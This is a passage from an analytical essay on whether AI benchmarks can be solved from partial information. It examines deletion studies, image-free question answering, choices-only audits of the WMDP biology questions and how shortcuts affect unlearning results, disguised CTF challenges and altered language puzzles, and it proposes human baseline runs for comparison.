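Success on a stripped test therefore does not by itself prove the test invalid. Some students probably relied on surface clues, since the questionnaires also recorded guessing and personal knowledge. Others inferred the content of a text from fragments, which is close to the skill a reading test is meant to measure, even though it isn't reading the passage. Whether that counts against the test depends on what someone wants to conclude from the score. A virologist who reconstructs a missing laboratory problem from the answer options shows real knowledge of virology, but not necessarily the ability to diagnose the problem from its symptoms. *Test-Time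 Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) found that reasoning models given only the choices also used strategies beyond shallow cues. A solvability check is therefore more useful if it records how people solved the stripped tasks as well as how many they solved.

The SAT studies had no models to compare with the students. *Automatic Generation and Evaluation of Reading Comprehension Test Items* (2024) had people, GPT-4 and Llama 2 answer the same reading questions with and without the text. Questions written by people were the hardest for all three to guess without the text. GPT-4's accuracy differed from people's, but having the text raised both by a similar number of points. Two groups with similar gains can still keep different shares of their accuracy without the text if one scores higher overall. The human averages also come from only ten texts, with about 185 answers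 in the version without the text, which gives a margin of error of about 7 points.

### Deleting words until the model would change its mind

In two well-known machine-learning experiments, researchers removed nearly all of a task and then had people attempt what was left. How they chose what to remove still matters, even though the models are obsolete.

*Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) describes an algorithm that searched for the shortest version of each question that kept the model's answer the same. It removed the words that mattered least to the model's confidence, one at a time, and left the rest of the task intact. Often only one or two words of the question remained. In one case, the model had a paragraph about Nikola Tesla and a question about how he spent an investor's money. The algorithm cut the question to the word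 "did", and the model still gave the right answer, with more confidence than before.

Feng and colleagues then took 200 examples per task that the model had answered correctly and showed the original and reduced versions to separate groups of online workers.

| Task | People, original | People, reduced | Model, both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the answer to a question in a paragraph | 80.6% | 31.7% | 100% |
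| Recognise that a second sentence follows from a first | 76.4% | 27.7% | 100% |
| Recognise that it neither follows nor contradicts | 55.4% | 52.7% | 100% |
| Recognise that it contradicts the first | 76.2% | 60.6% | 100% |
| Answer a question about a photograph | 76.1% | 40.6% | 100% |

The score in the first row gives partial credit for overlapping words. The model's results are perfect by design, because the researchers chose examples it had answered correctly and the algorithm kept the model's answers the same.

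People's results are less clear than the large falls in their accuracy suggest. On the sentence pairs, their accuracy, averaged equally over the three labels, fell from 69% to 47%. Always giving the same answer would average 33%. People's retained share was therefore about 0.38, so the reduced text was still of some use to them.

Deletion can also change the right answer. In one pair, the first sentence described a well-dressed man and woman dancing in the street, and the second described two men dancing there, which the dataset labels a contradiction. The algorithm cut the second sentence to "dancing", which follows from the first, so a person who reads the shortened pair correctly is marked wrong. Some of the drop in people's accuracy may come from cases like this, and anyone running a human solvability check on stripped tasks should look for them before treating a wrong answer as a failure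 to solve the task.

A second test avoided that problem. Workers saw the original next to two shortened versions, one from the algorithm and one with words deleted at random, and chose the shortened version they preferred. They split almost evenly on most tasks, but chose the algorithm's version 62% of the time for questions about photographs. The words that preserved the model's answer generally looked arbitrary to people.

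### Masking all but a twentieth of an image

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) did much the same with pictures in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories such as aeroplanes and ships. For each image, an algorithm repeatedly masked the pixels the classifier needed least, until 5% of the pixels remained.

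Four people tried to name the category of each of 100 such images and got 19.2% right on average, compared with 10% for guessing. An earlier estimate puts human accuracy on whole images at about 94%, which gives a retained share of 0.11. Carter and colleagues suggest that the people used colour, since a patch of blue may indicate an aeroplane or a ship.

| What remained of each image | Accuracy of three classifiers trained on whole images |
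|---|---|
| Everything | 92.5% to 95.2% |
| 5% of pixels, chosen by the algorithm | 92.5% to 94.8% |
| 5% of pixels, chosen at random | about 10% |

The bottom row shows how much the search contributed. These classifiers performed at chance on a random twentieth of an image's pixels, but kept almost all of their accuracy on the twentieth that the algorithm had selected to preserve it. The selected pixels were also specific to one classifier. One network classified a set of them with 94.8% accuracy, while a separately trained network of the same design reached only 25.8% on the same set.

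Carter and colleagues still had reason to think that the pixels contained real patterns. When they trained new classifiers on only the selected pixels, accuracy on other images reduced in the same way was almost as high as with whole images. But part of that accuracy might come from the selection itself. The algorithm had access to the whole image and the classifier's prediction, so its choice of pixels could carry information about the category that a new classifier could learn to use.

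Removing a part chosen in advance is a different experiment from having an algorithm search for whatever keeps a particular model confident. If someone deletes every SAT passage, the choice doesn't depend on the test-taker, so the score can fall to chance or stay where it was. If an algorithm chooses what to keep, the model's retained share will be close to 1 almost regardless of how it normally solves the task. People then see only what the algorithm kept, which was chosen without regard to what they would need. A fair comparison would also search for the words or pixels that let people keep answering correctly, and give those to the model.

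The search experiments establish that a model can give the right answer from material that means little to people, but they don't measure how much of its ordinary score depends on such material. An evaluator who kept trimming a virology question as long as the model's answer stayed the same, and then showed the result to virologists, would probably find a large gap between the model and the virologists even if the model understood the full question. Evaluators should therefore choose which part to delete before seeing any of the model's answers, and delete that part from every question.

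### Questions without their images

Image questions suit this kind of deletion well because the evaluator can withhold the picture and leave the text unchanged. In an early experiment, *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) found that people answered 40.8% of questions about photographs correctly without the photograph, 57.5% with only a caption, and 83.3% with the photograph. The multiple-choice version used people's guesses made without the photograph as wrong options, so that common sense alone would not be enough to pick the right one.

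The workers in *Visual7W* (2015) chose from four answers and scored 35.3% without the image and 96.6% with it, a retained share of 0.14. Without the image, they did best on "why" questions, at 43.9%, because the reasons people do things are often predictable.

In a third experiment, a model beat people at answering questions about pictures without seeing them. *Ask Your Neurons* (2015) reported that people scored 7.9% and a model trained on only the questions and answers scored 17.2%. The same kind of model scored only 19.4% with images, so it gained little from them. The model without images probably beat people because training had taught it which answers were common in that dataset, whereas the people had to rely on common sense. Letting people study some sample questions and answers first would have tested this.

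Recent work has focused on models. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) removed the images from six benchmarks and found that four leading models of late 2025 kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. This percentage is accuracy without images divided by accuracy with them, and it is not adjusted for guessing. The models often described the absent image in detail.

The retained share corrects for this. The table uses counts that Asadi and colleagues give for two of the benchmarks, and assumes five options per question:

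| Model and benchmark | With images | Without images | Simple ratio | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, microscopy | 61.5% | 43.8% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, microscopy | 68.8% | 32.1% | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.1, medical specialities | 65.5% | 43.9% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, medical specialities | 77.8% | 37.9% | 0.49 | 0.31 |

The correction makes the effect smaller but doesn't remove it. Gemini 3 Pro's results also conflict with the study's statement that every model's score without images was higher than the number of points it gained when images were added.

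Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on the public questions of a chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average, although the radiologists had the X-rays. This is strong evidence that the benchmark's wording reveals answers, but weaker evidence that other models rely on that wording, since they may not have learned the same patterns.

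When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. People always know when an image is missing, so a comparison with them should include a run in which the model is told this. A run without the warning is also useful, because the model may then use clues that it does not use when asked to guess.

Removing every question that any model answers correctly without the image can remove sound questions, because models sometimes guess correctly. Asadi and colleagues applied this rule with three models and removed about three-quarters of the questions in each of three benchmarks. If three models guess independently among five options, at least one will be right 49% of the time, so many of the removed questions may have been sound. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) tested a similar rule with five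 models and 4,751 questions. The rule flagged 61% of the multiple-choice questions, fewer than the 70% that guessing alone would have flagged. Among open-ended questions other than yes/no ones, where lucky guesses are rare, it flagged 17.5%.

Filtering this way also skews the remaining questions. On the reduced microscopy benchmark, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% even with the images, below the 20% expected from guessing. The filter kept only questions that the models got wrong from the text alone, so many of them probably have wording that points to a wrong answer.

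Some questions do depend on their images. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six open models answered 40% to 69% of the basic questions with the image and 5% to 9% without it.

### The missing human scores

Few of the recent studies have also tested people without the image. Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*. They asked 12 video models and a group of people about the order of steps in cooking videos, and in one version they replaced every frame with black. The people always chose the option saying that the answer could not be determined, while the models tended to answer from the text.

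This is good evidence that the models failed to notice or report missing information. It does not show whether people could have guessed the answers. Anyone who knows how to cook can put cutting, frying and serving in order without watching a video, and the participants might have done so if the test had forced them to choose. A human solvability check needs to require a guess and, ideally, include a separate question about whether the task contains enough information.

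*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shortened people's view of the image instead of removing it. Its 153 participants and 20 models, including recent ones such as Gemini 3.8 Flash, answered the same 960 questions. In the main experiment each question had two options, so guessing would score about 50%. People scored 66.9% after seeing an image for 80 milliseconds, and 81.0% when they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. The brief view therefore preserved just over half of their above-chance score. Without any image the models scored 49% to 60%, close to chance, but there is no matching figure for people.

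*AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination* (Miki, Hirano and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions from the exam, which are not publicly available online. On 94 questions from 2025, three leading models scored 77% to 81% without the images. Five radiologists who had recently passed the exam averaged 72% with the images, although they had to reconstruct their answers three months later, partly from memory.

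The images helped one model, Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 77% without them, 88% with them, and 69% when Miki and colleagues swapped in images from other questions. The high scores without images are harder to interpret. One question described a pregnant woman in her thirties with a suspected ovarian tumour and offered five diagnoses. A radiologist might use medical reasoning to rule out several from the history alone, while a model might instead be exploiting the way examiners write their options. Scores from radiologists who also lacked the images would help to distinguish these explanations.

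## Hazardous-knowledge questions that models answer from the choices alone

WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, raises the same doubt as the radiology exam. Three models answered about half of its biology questions correctly when they saw only the four answer choices, compared with the quarter expected from random guessing. No one appears to have published how well people do under the same conditions.

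### What WMDP contains

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a public test because developers' own tests were private and covered only a few routes to harm. Publishing questions about the dangerous material itself would have helped attackers, so the questions cover knowledge that leads up to that material, is closely related to it or forms one component of it. Academics and technical consultants mapped the steps an attacker would take, then wrote questions that might come up along the way. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question, and the team removed sensitive and export-controlled information. The work cost more than $200,000.

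The dataset has 3,668 four-choice questions. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) lists 1,273 on biology (WMDP-Bio), 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry.

Developers use WMDP to estimate how much hazardous knowledge a model has. Like Ho and Berg, Li and colleagues thought a low score was more informative than a high one. Scores are now high, with four open models scoring between 78.1% and 86.4% on the biology questions in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026). According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, human experts scored 60% on WMDP.

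Researchers also use WMDP to test unlearning, which means altering a trained model so that it loses particular knowledge. They try to lower the model's WMDP score without lowering its scores on general tests. WMDP is still used this way, though it is no longer useful for ranking leading models. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026), from November, uses WMDP accuracy as its main measure of forgetting. If a model can answer from clues in the options, its score may stay high even after it has lost the knowledge.

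### The choices-only prompt

A choices-only prompt produces a stripped version of a multiple-choice test by removing the question. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, used this procedure:

1. Delete the question and keep the four choices with their letters.
2. Put some solved examples in front, in the same form: four choices, then the correct letter. The number ranged from 5 to 25, depending on the benchmark.
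3. Ask the model for a letter. If it gives anything else, award 0.25, as if it had guessed.
4. Compare its accuracy with the score from always giving the most common letter.

Four open models answered questions from three general benchmarks using only the choices, and they clearly beat the comparison score in 11 of the 12 model-benchmark pairs. The best result was 58.5%, by Llama 2 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. People wrote HellaSwag's correct answers and a model wrote the wrong ones, so differences in style may have revealed the answers.

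To find out how the models did it, Balepur and colleagues altered the prompt in three more ways. To test for memorisation, they kept the question but made all four choices copies of the right answer, left them blank, or removed them. A model that had memorised the correct letter could still give it. The models beat the comparison score only once, and barely. This is good evidence that they had not memorised the exact questions with their letters, but the test would not detect a model that had learned the questions with the choices in another order.

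Next they showed the model one choice at a time and asked whether it was correct. The model scored 1/*k* of a point if it accepted *k* choices including the right one, nothing if it accepted only wrong choices, and 0.25 if it rejected all four. On two of the benchmarks, models did worse this way than when they saw the choices together, so they must have been comparing the choices, not just reacting to a suspicious word in one of them.

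Finally, the models had to guess the missing question and then answer it. In 43 cases on a school science test, Llama 2 answered correctly after guessing a question that one of the choices could answer. In 42% of those cases, the guessed question meant the same as the original.

### The audit of WMDP-Bio

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied the choices-only prompt to WMDP-Bio. They had removed text about dual-use biology from their models' training data and needed a test of whether the models lacked that knowledge. They gave three existing models only the answer choices for all 1,273 questions, and all three models chose correctly on 405 (31.8%). The researchers treated these questions as open to shortcuts and kept the other 868 as a more robust test.

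| Model | Choices only, all 1,273 | Choices only, the remaining 868 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.7% | 33.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 51.4% | 28.7% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 50.1% | 26.8% |

The last column comes from subtracting the 405 questions that all three models answered correctly from each model's total. Two of the models are close to chance on the remaining questions, but Llama 3.3 still does better. A fourth model might do better than any of them, because the selection removed only questions that these three could all answer.

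Luck explains very few of the 405 questions. Three solvers guessing independently among four choices would all be right on one question in 64, or about 20 of the 1,273. Removing only the questions that all three get right therefore discards far fewer sound questions than removing every question that any model gets right.

But the models tend to get the same questions right. If their answers were independent, the accuracies in the table would put all three right on 0.547 × 0.514 × 0.501 = 14% of the questions, or about 179. The actual number is more than twice that. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) points out that developers train their models on heavily overlapping collections of text, which makes the models' outputs alike. Models with similar training are likely to know the same biology and respond to the same clues. Two of these three also come from the same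 developer, Meta.

One such clue is answer length. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, found that the longest answer is correct in 42% of WMDP-Bio questions. O'Brien and colleagues reported 46%, perhaps because they measured length or handled ties differently. Three models that always chose the longest answer would all be right on at least 535 questions, more than the audit found. Agreement among three models is therefore much weaker evidence than three separate confirmations.

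Farrell and colleagues also noticed that "All of the above" and similar options are usually correct in WMDP-Bio. They tried to isolate real knowledge by keeping only the 172 questions that a small model, Gemma 2B, answered correctly in all 24 possible orders of the choices. The model also got 39 of these right in every order without seeing the question. Reordering the choices rules out a preference for a particular letter, but not a preference for the longest answer.

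Llama 3.3 is unlikely to have achieved the best result by memorizing WMDP, because its training data reportedly ends in December 2023 and Li and colleagues released WMDP in March 2024. The other two models could have been trained on the questions, but they scored slightly lower.

We also need the models' scores with the question included to calculate how much of their above-chance score they keep without it. If Llama 3.3 scored between 78% and 86% with the question, the range for the four open models in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, it kept roughly half.

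### How the shortcuts change conclusions about removing knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues then gave the full questions to their own models, one trained on unfiltered data, one on strongly filtered data and one on weakly filtered data. The strong filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of specialised biology vocabulary. The weak filter did the same for most of the training, but in the last stage it kept such documents if a classifier labelled them harmless.

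| Model | All 1,273 | The 405 shortcut questions | The remaining 868 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

The filters lowered accuracy by 12 or 13 points on the full set and by 9 points on the remaining 868 questions, where the unfiltered model scored closer to chance. As a share of that model's above-chance score, the strong filter removed a little under half on both sets, while the weak filter removed more on the 868 (51%) than on the full set (42%).

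The strong filter has the lower score on the full set, but on the 868-question subset the weak filter's score is lower by seven questions. That gap is far too small to show which filter works better. The strong filter's figures are slightly inconsistent, since its scores on the two subsets imply 39.3% overall.

The length clue matters more for interpreting these results. A solver that knew no biology and always chose the longest answer would score at least 42%, so the filtered models' overall scores of about 40% are no evidence that they kept any of the knowledge. Compared with the 25% expected from random guessing, the same scores would suggest that the models still knew a good deal. The 34% on the remaining questions is harder to interpret, because no one has reported what the longest-answer rule scores there.

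Filtering lowered accuracy on the 405 shortcut questions by 24 points with the strong filter and 17 with the weak one, more than on the other questions. This is surprising, because removing biology text should have made little difference if the unfiltered model had been relying entirely on surface clues. Filtering may also have removed practice at multiple-choice tests, but when O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on nearly 99,000 more multiple-choice documents, both gained only about 2 points on the other 868 questions. The unfiltered model seems to have used real knowledge on many of the supposed shortcut questions, at least when it could read them. Giving the filtered and unfiltered models only the choices would show whether answering without the question also takes biology knowledge.

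O'Brien and colleagues also tried a format in which the model rates each answer separately, without seeing the four together, so it cannot choose the longest or the odd one out. The filtered models fell to chance. Circuit breaking, a rival method that disrupts a trained model's internal processing of harmful topics, did slightly better than filtering on the multiple-choice questions and slightly worse in this format. The way the test presents the answers therefore partly determines which method appears to remove more knowledge.

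Other unlearning researchers have cut WMDP down in different ways, which makes their results hard to compare. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) started from a set without duplicates or skill-based questions and kept only questions with answers shorter than 60 characters. It then dropped those on which the main model did worse than chance, which left 144 biology questions.

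### When a model works out the missing question

A good objection to calling all 405 questions flawed is that a model uses knowledge of the subject when it infers the missing question from four technical statements and answers it. Some SAT students did something similar when they reconstructed a missing passage.

*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* provides the best evidence for this. Its experiments ran three general benchmarks on 12 models that can write out their reasoning before they answer. All 12 beat chance when shown only the choices, and GPT-5 answered 55.7% of school science questions correctly. Researchers then classified 180 written explanations from three of the models, 90 that led to right answers and 90 that led to wrong ones.

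Some explanations relied on shallow clues. In one question about heat-producing reactions, the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle, and the model chose the engine because it was the only item that does not belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, also a correct answer, the model chose the bottle. But most explanations involved recalling facts, ruling out false options, noticing what several options had in common or guessing what the question was. Shallow clues were more common when the model got the answer wrong.

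When a model tried to guess the question and then answered correctly, its guess matched the meaning of the original 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it answered wrongly. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the figures were 77% and 13%. These gaps fit the idea that inferring the question helped the models answer, but they could also arise if the models had seen some of the questions in training. The researchers couldn't rule that out, though none of the guesses matched an original word for word.

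Written reasoning is also an uncertain guide to how a model reached its answer. Still, GPT-5 could predict a model's choice from its explanation more than 90% of the time, and the explanations mentioned clues that the researchers had planted. These results make the explanations useful evidence, but a model may have used a clue that its explanation doesn't mention.

*Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* (2024) tested whether models that can answer from the choices alone also ignore the question when they are given it, using a set of questions designed to penalise this. Models that depended on the choices much more than others should have dropped in the rankings. None dropped enough to suggest such dependence, so multiple-choice tests may still rank models' knowledge reasonably well. This is only partly reassuring for a dangerous capability test, because developers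 compare scores with fixed thresholds, and a shortcut that raises every model's score equally does not change the ranking.

The objection is stronger for WMDP, which is meant to measure knowledge, than for a troubleshooting test, because a model needs some of that knowledge to tell which of four statements about virology are false.

### Separating inference from guessing

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that tries to tell these cases apart automatically. Its example is a question whose choices are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might choose the soda can because soda is the only drink. Or it might infer that the question is about recycling because the other three don't degrade, and choose the can because it is recyclable. The answer is the same, but the model uses relevant knowledge only in the recycling case.

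BenchMarker gives three models only the answer choices and asks each to pick an answer and then guess the original question. GPT-5 judges whether each guessed question means the same as the real one. The tool takes a majority vote of the three models and reports a shortcut only when they find the right answer but fail to recover the question.

To check the judge, one of the researchers labelled 271 questions by hand. A second labelled 50 of the same questions and agreed with the first on more than 80% of them. GPT-5 agreed with the human labels 82% of the time, compared with 64% for a judge that always answered "no shortcut". Its Cohen's kappa was 0.61, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is good enough to pick out benchmarks worth a closer look, but the judge will misclassify a fair number of individual questions.

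The 82% also doesn't measure how often a reported shortcut was the real reason for a model's success, because the human labellers decided only whether two questions had the same meaning. A model could choose the soda can because it is the only drink, then come up with the recycling question, and BenchMarker would clear the question. It would also clear a question that the model had memorised, unless its separate search for copies on the web found one. Conversely, a model may use real expertise to rule out three false statements and still guess the wrong question, which BenchMarker would report as a shortcut.

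The 12 benchmarks audited with BenchMarker do not include WMDP. Running the tool on the 405 questions would take little compute and give a rough estimate of how many of them models answer by inferring the question from the choices. But judging whether two virology questions are equivalent requires some knowledge of virology, so experts would have to check the judge again.

### The missing human run

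The WMDP audit tested only models, so it can't show whether people can also answer from the choices alone. The 60% baseline comes from experts who saw the questions. A human solvability check would add three more groups: experts without the questions, and novices with and without them. WMDP suits this check well because it is public and sensitive material has already been removed.

The groups without questions would have to choose an answer for every item and then write down what they think the question was. They should see the same kind of solved examples as the models. Experts should get items from their own specialities, since a virologist may fail on an unfamiliar topic even when the choices contain enough information for a specialist to answer.

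| Experts, choices only | Novices, choices only | What it would suggest about the models |
|---|---|---|
| Near 25% | Near 25% | They use something people lack, such as memory of the questions, faint patterns in the wording or much broader knowledge |
| Well above 25% | Near 25% | They probably use biology, so their success is partly a sign of the intended knowledge |
| Well above 25% | About as high as experts | They can use clues that are open to anyone, and WMDP scores are too high for people and models alike |

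If experts scored 45% without the questions and 60% with them, their retained share would be 20/35, or 0.57, about the same as the estimate for Llama 3.3. It would then be hard to argue that the model was doing anything unusual. If experts scored only 30% without the questions, the model's success would need another explanation.

Testing novices who can see the questions would help to interpret the experts' 60%. If the novices scored 45%, only 15 of the experts' 35 points above chance would reflect expertise. If they did nearly as well as the experts, WMDP would hardly be measuring specialised knowledge. Evaluators should also tell some novices beforehand that the longest answer is often correct. Models may have learned to choose the longest answer from the many exams in their training data, and a novice who always did so would score at least 42%. Without this group, evaluators might mistake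 ordinary test-taking skill for something only models can do.

Comparing people's results on the 405 shortcut questions with their results on the other 868 would also help. If people who see only the choices do much better on the 405, the text contains clues that people can use. If they do equally well on both sets, whatever distinguishes the 405 is probably specific to models. The written guesses would be useful here too, because experts who work out the missing question and answer it are showing knowledge, while those who write "no idea, but B looks more carefully worded" have found a flaw in the test.

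## Rewording, disguising and slightly changing a task

Deleting the question from a test can show that the answer options reveal too much. It is a poor way to find out whether a model has memorised the question, because the model may need to see the question to recognise it. To test for memorisation, evaluators instead alter the full task so that the old solution either still works or no longer does.

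*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an old riddle in which a cowboy rides into town on Friday and rides away three days later, also on Friday. The solver has to explain how, and the answer is that Friday is his horse. An equivalent version might turn the cowboy into a preacher and the town into a village, and Friday would still be the horse. In the changed version, the cowboy rides out on Monday, so there is no trick, because Monday is three days after Friday.

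A model that relies on memory fails differently on the two versions. On the equivalent version, it loses points only if the new wording keeps it from recognising the riddle, so the tasks it has memorised best are the most likely to go undetected. On the changed version, recognising the riddle causes the mistake, because the model answers that the horse is called Friday. That error is more informative than a lower score, because a task that has only become harder should produce various wrong answers, not mainly the right answer to the original.

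### How Evolve-CTF disguises a hacking exercise

A capture-the-flag challenge (CTF) is a program or system with a deliberate weakness. Anyone who exploits the weakness recovers a secret string, the flag, which proves that they succeeded. Evaluators often take these challenges from public competitions, so models may have trained on them.

Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026), in *Capture the Flags*, introduced Evolve-CTF, a tool that makes equivalent versions of challenges written in the programming language Python. In one of the simplest challenges, the solver gets an encrypted message and the program that encrypted it, which shifts each letter according to its position. The solver has to reverse the shifts. Evolve-CTF leaves what the program does alone and alters how it looks:

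- Renaming gives the program's variables, functions and classes random names.
- Insertion adds loops, conditionals, functions or comments that make no difference to the result. It takes careful analysis to see that an inserted loop never runs.
- Combined insertion adds all four, with fewer of each, so that the program ends up about as long as with one kind.
- Obfuscation, by a separate tool called PyObfuscator, renames everything, encrypts the text inside the program and compresses the code.

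A version can have no insertions, one of the four kinds, or all four. Each of these six options can be combined with renaming, obfuscation, both or neither, which makes 24 versions of each challenge, including the original.

Honarvar and colleagues made versions of 16 challenges and gave them to 13 configurations of nine models released between June and December 2025, including Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. Some models ran both with and without extra reasoning, which made little difference. Each configuration attempted every version five times, for a total of 24,960 runs. In each run, the model could execute commands and Python code, submit up to three flags and use up to 200,000 tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write.

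| Version | Runs solved | Estimate without the three easiest challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.0% | 98% |
| Renaming | 97.3% | 97% |
| Inserted comments | 97.0% | 96% |
| Inserted conditionals | 95.1% | 94% |
| Inserted functions | 94.3% | 93% |
| Inserted loops | 88.5% | 86% |
| Combined insertions | 64.0% | 56% |
| Combined insertions and renaming | 55.7% | 45% |
| Obfuscation | 28.4% | 12% |

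Three of the challenges require little more than running a program, and nearly all the models solved them however heavily the tool had obfuscated the code. The last column assumes that the models always solved these three. The other 13 challenges require understanding the code, and the models almost always failed them once it was obfuscated.

Combining the four kinds of insertion lowered the score by 34 points, twice the 17-point total of their separate effects. Renaming also lowered the score more when the code was already cluttered, by about eight points on top of the combined insertions compared with less than one point on the original programs.

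### Memory or extra work

A model that had memorised the original programs would do worse on the disguised ones, but so might a model that had never seen the originals. To check that each version was still solvable, Honarvar and colleagues ran the working solution written by the challenge's author. This is good evidence that a version can be solved, but not that it is as easy as the original. Running a finished script skips the work of reading the code and finding the weakness, which the added clutter makes harder.

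The run records suggest that the disguises added a lot of work. Models used command-line tools 4,440 times on the original challenges and 8,776 times on the versions with combined insertions. Much of the increase came from grep, a text-search program, which they used at most 26 times on the originals and 1,786 times on the cluttered versions, often to find the few lines that mattered.

In 97.9% of failures the model ran out of tokens, and in only 1.1% it submitted three wrong flags. By the scores above, obfuscated code produced about 85% of all failures, so these figures mostly describe that version. But even if all the wrong-flag failures had come from the other versions, they would make up fewer than 8% of the failures there. Honarvar and colleagues chose the token limit because it was well above what the original challenges needed, and they acknowledge that a larger one might have turned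 some failures into successes.

Obfuscation also makes the task require a new skill. The models that got past it usually noticed that the code was compressed and wrote a script to unpack it. In one failed run, DeepSeek V3.2 made a syntax error in its script, tried several other approaches and had too few tokens left by the time it had unpacked the code. A low score on these versions may mean that a model is bad at unpacking code, even if it could easily have exploited the weakness underneath.

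The models probably didn't rely on familiar names in the code, because renaming barely lowered their scores. They probably hadn't memorised the flags either, or they would have done well on obfuscated code too. An obfuscated program behaves as before, so it should presumably yield the same flag, which they could have submitted without reading the code. But a model that vaguely remembered how to solve a challenge might have saved enough effort on the original to stay within its budget, then lost that advantage when the code was obfuscated. The scores are compatible with this, and also with no memorisation at all.

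The choice of challenges also limits the conclusions. Honarvar and colleagues started with 38 challenges that had Python solutions and kept only those that several models from earlier in 2025 could reliably solve, because making an impossible challenge harder would show nothing. This was sensible for measuring robustness, but it favours challenges that were easy or that models had memorised. It also meant that success rates started near 100% and had almost no room to improve.

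### A human run for disguised code

Honarvar and colleagues did not test people. The most useful comparison would be with experienced CTF players who had not seen these challenges. Each player would get a random mix of original challenges and challenges with combined insertions. They would have the same tools as the models but no AI help. The time limit should be generous for the originals, as the models' token limit was, and evaluators should record how long each solution takes. People might solve nearly every challenge with insertions but need twice as long, which would mean the insertions had made the task harder while hardly changing the success rate.

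If the players' success rate also fell by 34 points, added difficulty could explain the models' whole fall. If it fell by only 10, something that affects models more than people would have to explain the other 24 points. The cause could be the models remembering the original challenges, or clutter using up a model's token budget faster than a person's time. Evaluators could tell these apart by disguising newly written challenges, which the models can't remember, in the same way.

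Obfuscated versions need their own comparison, with people who know how to unpack code. Otherwise both groups might fail because they lack a skill that the original challenge didn't test.

### Disguised languages

*LingOly-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a study of language puzzles, includes the kind of human run that Evolve-CTF lacks. It used 82 problems from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad, a school competition. Each gives words or sentences in a usually obscure language, with translations, and the solver has to work out the grammar and translate new ones. A model that already knows the language can skip the reasoning, so experts wrote rules for swapping each problem's letters, which made the language unrecognisable but kept the patterns. With the letters swapped, the best models' scores fell from about 59% to 48%.

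The researchers then recruited 172 people online and gave each of them one of six easier problems, either original or disguised:

| | Original | Disguised | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 21.7% | 16.0% | 5.7 points |
| Models, on average | 27.8% | 15.0% | 12.8 points |

The excess drop is 7.1 points. Without the human run, evaluators could easily have attributed the full 12.8-point drop to the models' knowledge of the languages.

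These results are fragile. Random answers would have scored about 9%, and only half the participants did better than that. People lost 46% of their margin above chance and the models lost 69%, which is a less striking contrast than the one between their falls in percentage points. The difference also varies by problem. The models' scores fell at least 24 points more than people's on two of the problems, but people's scores fell further on two others, and each of these figures is based on about 14 people per version.

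The size of the excess drop also depends on the choice of models. Elsewhere, Khouja and colleagues report that models averaged 45% and 37% on the problems in the human study, which would reduce the excess drop to about 3 points. They don't explain why these figures differ from those in the table. They also report that models trained to reason before answering fell about as much as people did, so the human results give little reason to suspect that anything beyond the unfamiliar spelling caused those models' drop.

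Two further tests help explain the drop in the other models. When the researchers removed the information needed to solve the problems, GPT-4o still got 8% of the original questions right, but only 2% of the disguised ones. It had translated some sentences directly, including one into Welsh. Scores also fell by a similar amount on five problems that the Olympiad had not yet published online. The models can't have memorised those answers, so knowledge of the languages is a better explanation. This is leakage without contamination, because the answer comes from knowledge that the model acquired legitimately but that the puzzle was not supposed to test.

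### Altered analogies

Lewis and Mitchell ran the best-known comparison of people and models on altered tasks. When they moved the blank in grids of digits, GPT-4 did much worse, but people did as well as before. They also tested stories and strings of letters.

In the story test, the solver reads one story and decides which of two others is more analogous to it, meaning that its events have the same causes. GPT-4 was right on all 18 problems when the correct story came first, but on 13 of them when the order was swapped. People scored 78% in either order.

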